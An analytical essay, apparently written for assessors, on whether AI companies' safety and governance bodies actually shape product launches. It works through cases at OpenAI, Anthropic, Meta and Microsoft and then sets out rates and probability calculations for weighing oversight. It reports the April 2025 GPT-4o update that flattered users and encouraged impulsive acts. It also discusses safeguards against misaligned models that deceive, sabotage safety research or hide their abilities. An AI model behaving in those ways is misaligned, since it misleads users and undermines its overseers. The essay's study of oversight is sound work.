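False information may leave a governance body worse off than no information, because its members think they have done their job. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

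Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, described in court a pattern of Altman misleading the board. She testified that the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that they were getting the information they needed to make decisions. TechCrunch reports that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it, but they could hardly have used any authority over a launch they didn't know about.

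McCauley and Toner both voted to remove Altman, so they have an interest in showing that they had good reason. The claim about the three enhancements is easier to check than a general complaint about candour, because the safety board either approved each one or didn't. Directors can guard against this kind of failure by asking for the approval documents instead of a summary, and an assessor can do the same.

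### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group was also new. Three people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said in the article, which the Sun Journal republished.

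The testers compressed their evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Fortune (2024) cites sources who put the period at nine days. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He added that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

Several details in his account count in OpenAI's favour. In April, realising that time would be short, he agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests before the final model was ready, and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

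The fallback plan matters because, with a tested alternative available, executives could have rejected the newer version and kept the event date. Executives who must choose between launching a model and cancelling an event have a strong reason to interpret test results favorably. An assessor who looked only at the length of the testing period would miss this.

But the Safety Advisory Group's position was still weak. The preparations included warning the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. In effect, OpenAI set the launch date first and gave the reviewers whatever time was left. The group could have identified an obvious danger in that time, but would have struggled to follow up an ambiguous result, such as one that called for a new experiment.

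The hurry may not have changed the outcome, since even the critics expected GPT-4o to pass. The case is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about GPT-4o's safety. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. If reviewers asked for that restriction, they influenced the launch, but OpenAI didn't say who asked for it.

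The information available to outsiders in May 2024 was more reassuring. In describing its safety practices, OpenAI said that more than 70 external experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it would not release a model above a "Medium" level of risk until it had added enough safeguards. Both statements can be true even when staff rush the tests. The most visible warning was Jan Leike's resignation days after the launch, but he complained publicly about the company's priorities without describing the GPT-4o tests.

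The details came out in July, two months after the launch, because employees spoke to a newspaper. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing had been shortened, which is a reason to check whether OpenAI kept that promise. An assessor could compare the number of days between each model's final version and its launch, starting with GPT-4o.

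### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and describes a decision to launch despite testers' doubts.

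OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. Together with other changes, it also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

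OpenAI then reviewed the update in four ways:

- Automated tests measured its abilities and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Experienced model designers talked to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- Safety tests checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. These tests could block a launch, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
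- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, and seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was overriding the testers' "vibe checks" on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

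"Overruled" is a fair description, but the testers were model designers rather than a risk governance body, and OpenAI doesn't report that any of them asked for a delay. They also hadn't identified the problem precisely. Some were more concerned about the model's change in tone and style than about flattery.

Hindsight also makes the testers' doubts look more decisive than they were. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had said that every one felt slightly off, executives had some reason to discount the comment, but ignoring it was a much worse mistake if testers had said it only about this update. The testers' notes on the earlier updates would show which is true.

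The Preparedness Framework would not have helped much, because flattery is not among the catastrophic risks it covers. The people who noticed something wrong therefore had no power to block the update, and the tests that could have blocked it were designed to detect other problems.

Outsiders could see the model's flattery almost immediately, but not how OpenAI had decided to launch the update. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little detail in its release notes. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. It disclosed the testers' doubts on 2 May.

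Other staff explanations were more technical. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer, who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and the head of model behaviour, who said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. Neither explains why OpenAI went ahead after its testers had raised doubts. OpenAI's admission, made against its interest, does address this, although the company didn't name who made the decision.

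OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would publish known limitations with each update.

This promise covers deception, which the Preparedness Framework does not, so it may explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If the launch file for GPT-6.1 cites the promise, then OpenAI's response to an earlier failure changed a later product decision. Otherwise, executives may have withheld the model simply because they disliked what they saw.

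### The wellbeing council and adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman proposed letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica. When critics including the investor Mark Cuban objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company planned to release this "adult mode" at the start of 2026.

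OpenAI chose its own council of outside advisers on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the feature, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

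Two figures supported the second objection. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have had access.

OpenAI kept the plan after the January meeting. Responding to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, a spokesperson still described an upcoming product that would write sexual text but not generate explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At that stage, the company appeared to be overruling its council.

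In March 2026, OpenAI suspended the plan indefinitely. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to employees' and investors' concerns about social and reputational risks and doesn't credit the council. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence about motives. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said adult mode was still coming.

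The council's unanimous objection did not stop the plan in January, but two months later the company did what the council wanted, apparently for other reasons. There are at least three possible explanations. The faulty age checks might have been enough to hold back the product even if the council had never met. Employees and investors might have reached the same view independently. Or the council might have influenced them indirectly, since a phrase like "sexy suicide coach" in a national newspaper can make investors worry about a company's reputation.

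The dates and wording of the internal objections would help to distinguish between these explanations. If employees or investors cited the council's arguments, the council contributed to the result even though executives had not followed its advice. If they objected before January, the council probably added little. Influence through a leak would also suggest that the council's formal role was weak, because its advice would have worked only after it became public.

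Outsiders knew about the proposal from October, and by early 2026 they could see that OpenAI had missed its planned date, but not whether advisers, engineers or lawyers were responsible. According to The Decoder, Altman had announced the feature on X without telling his own staff. Announcing a product before advisers have discussed it can be a warning sign. If they first discuss it three months later and object, they are asking the chief executive to take back a public promise.

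### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

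Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist, according to the document itself. Of these, the chief ethicist's title suggests the clearest duty to object. The Reuters text appears in Global News and in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. The Decoder reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said such content was "inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been allowed. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms AI Guidelines Letting Chatbots Flirt With Children* reports that the company also acknowledged enforcing its rules inconsistently. But inconsistent enforcement can't fully explain the problem, because a chatbot that flirted with a child would have been following this document.

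Mistakenly approving general standards can do more damage than mistakenly approving one launch. Once the standards permit something, a product team that builds it has no reason to ask for another review, and a reviewer who later objects has to argue against a rule that senior colleagues have already approved. An audit that compared Meta's chatbots with Meta's own standards could have found them compliant.

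Before August 2025, outsiders could have discovered the behaviour by opening test accounts registered to teenagers and recording what the chatbots said. But they needed the document to learn that the company had permitted the behaviour in writing, and who had given that permission.

Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers that were romantic or about self-harm. US senators demanded that it disclose its revised policy. These changes affected what the chatbots could say but left unexplained how the passages had got past so many reviewers, who were presumably still approving other standards.

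There are several possible explanations for the signatures. The reviewers may have read the passages about children and accepted them. They may have signed a 200-page document after reading only the parts that concerned their own department, perhaps assuming that someone else had checked the rules on children. Or some of them may have objected, lost the argument and then signed, which would mean they were overruled. An assessor should ask Meta for the dated drafts, the reviewers' comments on the passages about children, and the instructions telling each signatory what they were approving.

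## When the rules change instead of the launch

A safety committee can find that every launch complies with the company's rules and still have no effect, because somebody changed the rules first. Suppose a safety framework requires a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter for a new model stops 90%. The company can delay the launch and improve the filter, or it can lower the requirement to 90% and then have the committee certify compliance.

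The most obvious way for a company to change the rules is to lower the required safeguard. It can also raise the capability threshold so that the model falls below it, or narrow the rule so that it no longer covers the product. It can even leave the text unchanged and reinterpret it so that the launch complies.

### How to compare versions

The first step is to collect every dated version of the rules. Anthropic (2026) makes this fairly easy by listing each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, some with a redline, a copy marked to show what changed. Version 3.0, the most thorough rewrite, is listed without one, so an assessor has to compare it with the previous version. Web pages are harder to follow because companies change them without version numbers. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs such changes, detected on 19 August 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised its safety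 page and replaced some of the featured documents, including the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which was still in force.

The second step is to mark each change as stricter, looser or clearer. A change is looser if it permits a launch that the old text would have stopped, and stricter if it stops a launch that the old text would have permitted. It is clearer if both texts lead to the same decision for every model the company has or will soon have.

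Assessors should do this marking themselves. OpenAI's change log for April 2025 used the verb "clarify" to describe a new permission to adjust safeguards after a rival's release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models retrained for a particular use). None of the twelve key changes in the log mentions this.

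The remaining steps are to compare the dates of the changes with the release calendar, find out who approved each change, and record the published reasons. The table shows the main entries for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Change | Marking | Nearest launch or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Looser | Its latest evaluations had been three days late |
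| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define its next safety level in advance | Looser | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Looser | GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the same week |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| February 2026 | OpenAI published a narrow reading of its rule on misalignment safeguards | Disputed | GPT-5.3-Codex, at the same time |
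| February 2026 | Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on competitors | Looser | Its first Mythos-class models, the same month |
| April 2026 | Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter | None obvious |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Looser or clearer | It said it had met the threshold four months later |
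| August 2026 | OpenAI required monitoring of more training runs | Stricter | GPT-6 Astra, two weeks later |

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework allows it to release a model at the High threshold if the safeguards are sufficient. The two rules are more similar than they look, because OpenAI used to test a model's capabilities again after adding safeguards.

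The clause on rivals more clearly loosens the rules. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and share information showing that its own safeguards are stronger, as well as meet the conditions on overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival.

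Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The conditions partly address his concern, but two of them become easier to meet when the rival behaves worse. A reckless release raises the risk the world already faces, so OpenAI can more easily argue that its own model adds little risk. A company also needs very few safeguards to be more protective than a rival with almost none. The requirement to make a public acknowledgement is therefore the most useful condition for an outsider.

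A rival's release can also affect a launch without any announcement. The framework has the Safety Advisory Group consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker protection because a competitor's model is already available, and OpenAI could regard this as ordinary judgement rather than a change in its requirements. An assessor should check whether any Safeguards Report cites a competitor's model as a reason for accepting risk.

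OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained in September 2026 why GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release. So there is no public evidence that the clause has changed a launch.

### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements. The requirements define which kinds of thieves Anthropic must protect the model's weights against. Previously, the only insiders they explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a capable employee acting alone. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

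The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that so few employees were capable of stealing the model that they hardly affected the risk.

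This is a coherent argument, but Anthropic didn't mention any new finding that would explain the change's timing. One innocent explanation is that staff were checking a real model against the standard for the first time, which is when people notice that a requirement is badly defined. Or Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old standard in time. Its security team's assessment of Opus 4 against the old standard would show which is more likely. If the company already met that standard, the amendment didn't affect the launch. The number of employees with access to systems that process the weights would show how large the new exclusion was.

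Anthropic had loosened another relevant rule in March. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published after the Opus 4 launch, reported that the company had promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it had dropped a version of this promise because keeping it would add "unnecessary complexity". In its web summary of the same update, it mentioned only the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

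The loss was partial because Anthropic had defined some capability thresholds above ASL-3 and could test Opus 4 against them. But it hadn't fully specified the safeguards a model would need if it crossed one. In February 2026 the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted by PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering deployment too. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

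Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the July 2026 text, Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

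- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until it matches their protection.

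Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Commercial pressure to launch would be greatest in such a race, and even then the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. Its first Mythos-class models date from the same month. An assessor should ask whether anyone had tested those models against the old thresholds, and what the old policy would have required if they had crossed one.

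Anthropic openly said it wanted to rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it could have defined those levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Weakening a policy openly is better than doing it quietly, because outsiders can at least see what they have lost. Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the rewrite a broken commitment.

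Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks in November 2026. If the new July wording still applied, the policy probably did not require this delay, because the company had close competitors and little reason to think that all of them had contained the risk. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it, so the delay looks like a choice by executives, who could decide differently next time without violating the policy.

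### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, though OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued this also broke SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

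The model did have safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's list, which includes safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. The complaint was about different safeguards, meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, including the risk that it could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). The next column lists the required safeguards, including some against misalignment, but doesn't mention autonomy.

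OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as limiting the requirement in the safeguards column. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

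OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard has little purpose if the risk it addresses can't arise. But two other passages count against it. In a separate table, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category, although the column is headed "Potential response". An appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk. Under the framework, OpenAI could therefore have made its argument in a report, with supporting evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, but it instead used the argument to argue that the requirement didn't apply.

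This affects how much OpenAI had to prove. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The rule's wording also weakens the complaint. The disputed row requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", while its requirement for external deployment concerns misuse. On a literal reading, wide use by OpenAI's employees could have triggered the misalignment requirement, but use by customers could not. An assessor should therefore ask how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex, and from what date, as well as what happened at the public launch.

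A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed OpenAI's "full testing and governance process", and that expert judgements, including the Safety Advisory Group's, supported the finding on autonomy. So the group took part and the company could report full compliance, but the result depended on a favourable interpretation that OpenAI published with the model. It isn't clear whether the group chose that interpretation or only applied it.

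The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its response does not show which reading is correct.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it "as needed", provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it. A company that expects to miss a requirement therefore has a legal reason to amend that requirement before the launch. Stricter enforcement could lead to fewer breaches and more amendments, which would make it more important to compare versions of the plan. Assessors also need to compare the right documents, since OpenAI has had a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties since May 2026 and a similar complaint today might have to rest on that text.

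### OpenAI's rewrite after Astra

OpenAI released Astra under Version 2 of its framework, without changing the wording it had called ambiguous. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but the revision it promised in August 2026, which was supposed to govern the launch, wasn't ready.

OpenAI did change its practices, mostly by making them stricter. It had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but in August it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

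These practices are hard to compare with Version 2's rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed Astra was Critical, or that specifying the new controls satisfied the rule. An internal document that set out the Critical standard and was dated before the work resumed would support the second argument.

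In late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to "codify these practices" for training, but there was no new wording yet to compare with the old. Codifying means writing down what the company already does, so the danger is that OpenAI will define the Critical standard as the safeguards Astra already had, in which case Astra will comply by definition. When the new text appears, an assessor should check whether it keeps the duty to halt and whether it requires anything that Astra lacked on 3 September. It is worth saving a copy of Version 2 before then.

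### Telling learning from accommodation

Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had models that could test them, so some revision was inevitable. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

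The October 2024 change shows how hard it can be to judge a revision. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update extended the interval to six months. The timing makes the change look like an excuse for the missed deadline, but Anthropic reported the breach itself, and excusing a three-day delay didn't require three extra months. A careful reviewer might also accept its explanation that the short interval led to rushed tests. Penalising every revision would encourage companies to write vague rules that never need revising.

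The argument about pausing is more contentious. Anthropic says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

A long pause by one company could well have that result. But Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", and every leading developer can make the same argument about its rivals. The argument also applies only to rules that would hold a company back long enough to lose its position. It does little to justify weakening the rule on insiders, which might have required a few weeks of security work.

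The timing of a rule change is the easiest sign to check, but it can mislead, because companies often discover a bad rule when they first apply it to a real model. Over several revisions, it is more informative to check whether the changes loosen or tighten the rules, because a company that is learning should find some rules too lax and others too strict. Anthropic's smaller updates in 2026 did both. The company gave its trust more power over outside reviews, but it stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees.

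In July 2026, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not cross its threshold for AI-accelerated research, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold, so if the change was meant to avoid or postpone that finding, it didn't achieve much.

Published reasons for changing a rule are more convincing when they refer to something the company has learned since it wrote the rule, such as a failed test or an outside criticism, than when the company could have given them when it adopted the rule.

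It also matters whether the person who wants the launch can change the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. Anthropic's arrangement is better in principle, but its board can check management only if the directors know which upcoming launches a change would affect. The papers they received before approving the May 2025 amendment should show whether anyone mentioned Opus 4.

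The most direct test is to assess the next model against both the old and the new text. If the model passes both, the launch did not depend on the amendment. If it passes only the new one, the company changed the rule instead of the product and needs a good reason. A company could avoid much of this suspicion by applying looser rules only to models it starts testing after the amendment.

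## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

After reading the rules, requesting records and reconstructing a few launches, an assessor will probably have some evidence that a governance body influences product decisions and some that it doesn't. Rates help to weigh this evidence because they have to cover all launches, whereas a company can nearly always point to one that makes its committee look good. But companies can also improve a rate without improving oversight.

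### Five rates and how to game them

| Rate | How to calculate it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Launches reviewed | Launches the body reviewed before users had access, divided by all launches | Call a risky launch an "update" so that it drops out of the total, or send the body many trivial features |
| Launches changed | Launches that shipped differently because the body asked, divided by launches reviewed | Put something in the plan that the team is happy to give up, or count extra paperwork as a change |
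| Conditions met before release | Conditions that someone verified before users had access, divided by all conditions attached to approvals | Set easy conditions, or waive the difficult ones and leave them out of the total |
| Overrides | Launches that went ahead against the body's advice, divided by launches it advised against | Persuade the body to soften its advice before anyone records it |
| Days from a serious finding to release | Days between the first dated record of the problem and users' access | Record the problem late, or rate it as minor until a fix is ready |

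The share of launches changed by review depends on which launches are counted. Suppose a company launched 40 products, its committee reviewed ten, and five of those changed. The company could truthfully say that half of the reviewed launches changed, although review affected only one launch in eight. An assessor should compile the list of launches from release notes and access logs, not from the committee's agenda.

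It helps to calculate these rates together, because gaming one often worsens another. If a company sends its committee dozens of trivial features, the share of launches reviewed goes up, but the share of reviewed launches that are changed goes down.

Overrides are the hardest evidence to interpret. An override rate of zero may mean that executives follow the body's advice, or that the body has stopped giving advice they would reject. It can also result from how a company words its rules. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not let the Safety Advisory Group flatly oppose a launch, so the company may never have an override to report. An assessor should also count each launch that went ahead before the group received the evaluation or protection it had requested.

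The number of days between a finding and a release means little unless the assessor knows how the company used them. Two days may be enough to repair a filter, while a 40-day wait may be due to a shortage of chips. Counts are also better than percentages when a company has only a few major launches, because at five launches a year, a single one moves a rate by 20 percentage points.

### Microsoft's review counts

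Microsoft has published figures on its internal reviews since 2024. Employees must report a planned use of AI to the company's Sensitive Uses team if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure people physically or psychologically, or restrict human rights. The team then sets requirements for the project. A separate, larger process covers generative AI releases.

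Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (May 2024) counted more than 900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2026 edition put the total above 1,900, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Generative AI cases rose from more than 1,300 in 2024, according to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft's figures show that the reviewers are busy, but don't include how many projects the reviewers refused, delayed or changed, or how often senior leaders overrode them.

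Outsiders can't calculate the share of launches reviewed, because Microsoft doesn't say how many of its projects met the criteria. The cases also vary. Nearly 30% of the recent sensitive-use cases were custom projects for customers, not launches of Microsoft's own products. For generative AI, employees now answer a few factual questions and a tool directs them to the relevant requirements, so one case may involve a short form and another a long investigation.

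Microsoft's case studies are more informative than its totals. One covers Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and had a radiologist approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Microsoft credits a named body with particular safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do. But it doesn't say what the product team had planned beforehand, and hospitals might have insisted on a radiologist's approval anyway.

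Microsoft has also described refusing to support one customer's use of facial recognition. A law enforcement agency wanted to use the technology to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. According to Microsoft's undated training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an internal working group declined to support the use at traffic stops because the technology was too immature to prevent harm when it made mistakes. The group allowed a trial of the other two uses with human control and staff training, and the customer had to come back to Microsoft before going further.

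Turning down part of a paying customer's project is better evidence of influence than adding a filter. However, Microsoft chose this example to teach other organisations about its process, and left out the date, the customer and the value of the work. In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the broader claim that the company had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications.

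Totals for each outcome would be more useful than further examples. Microsoft could report how many of its 450 cases it approved unchanged, approved with conditions, refused, or approved over the reviewers' objections, and how many the product team withdrew. Publishing these five numbers would reveal very little about any one customer.

### What 20 approvals in a row show

If a governance body has reviewed 20 launches and blocked none, how strongly this counts against it depends on how many of those launches a body with real influence would have blocked.

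Suppose a substantive body would block 10% of launches. Its chance of approving all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. A nominal body never blocks anything, so it would approve all 20. A record of 20 approvals is therefore about eight times as likely under nominal oversight as under substantive oversight. An assessor who started with even odds would put the probability of substantive oversight at about 11%, which is 0.12 divided by 1.12.

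If anticipatory compliance cuts a substantive body's block rate to 2%, its chance of approving all 20 launches is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the record favours nominal oversight by only 1.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability of substantive oversight falls to about 40%, a much smaller drop than in the first case.

At a 2% block rate, the body would have to approve about 104 launches in a row before its record was as strong evidence against it as 20 straight approvals are at 10%. A company that releases a few major models a year would take decades to reach that number, so a lack of vetoes there is weak evidence unless the assessor can rule out anticipatory compliance, for instance by finding no mention of the body's standards in early plans.

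Microsoft's caseload of 450 a year is large enough for the number of refusals to be informative. A team that refused 2% of those cases would refuse about nine a year, and the chance of it refusing none would be about 1 in 9,000. If Microsoft reported zero refusals, anticipatory compliance that only lowered the refusal rate to 2% couldn't explain it.

The calculation also assumes that every launch was equally likely to deserve a block. If 15 of the 20 were minor updates that no sensible reviewer would have stopped, only the other five are informative. A body that blocks 10% of serious launches has a 59% chance of approving all five, which leaves the probability of substantive oversight at 37%.

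A single block can outweigh all the approvals, but it doesn't prove that oversight is substantive, because a company might hold back a product for commercial reasons and credit its committee. Suppose this happens in one of every 200 launches at a company with nominal oversight. The chance of seeing exactly one apparent block in 20 launches is then about 9%. Under substantive oversight, it is about 27%, whether the body blocks 10% or 2% of launches. If the two kinds of oversight seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing one apparent block raises the probability of substantive oversight to about 75%.

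Good documentation makes the block much more convincing. Suppose dated records show that executives wanted to launch, the body objected, and the company then waited. A nominal body would seldom leave a record like that, perhaps in one of every 2,000 launches. The probability of substantive oversight then rises to about 96%. So after finding one apparent block, an assessor will often learn more by investigating it thoroughly than by counting more approvals.

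### The question Zico Kolter declined to answer

An assessor can do this calculation only after finding out whether the body has ever blocked anything. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required safeguards for one. He said its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

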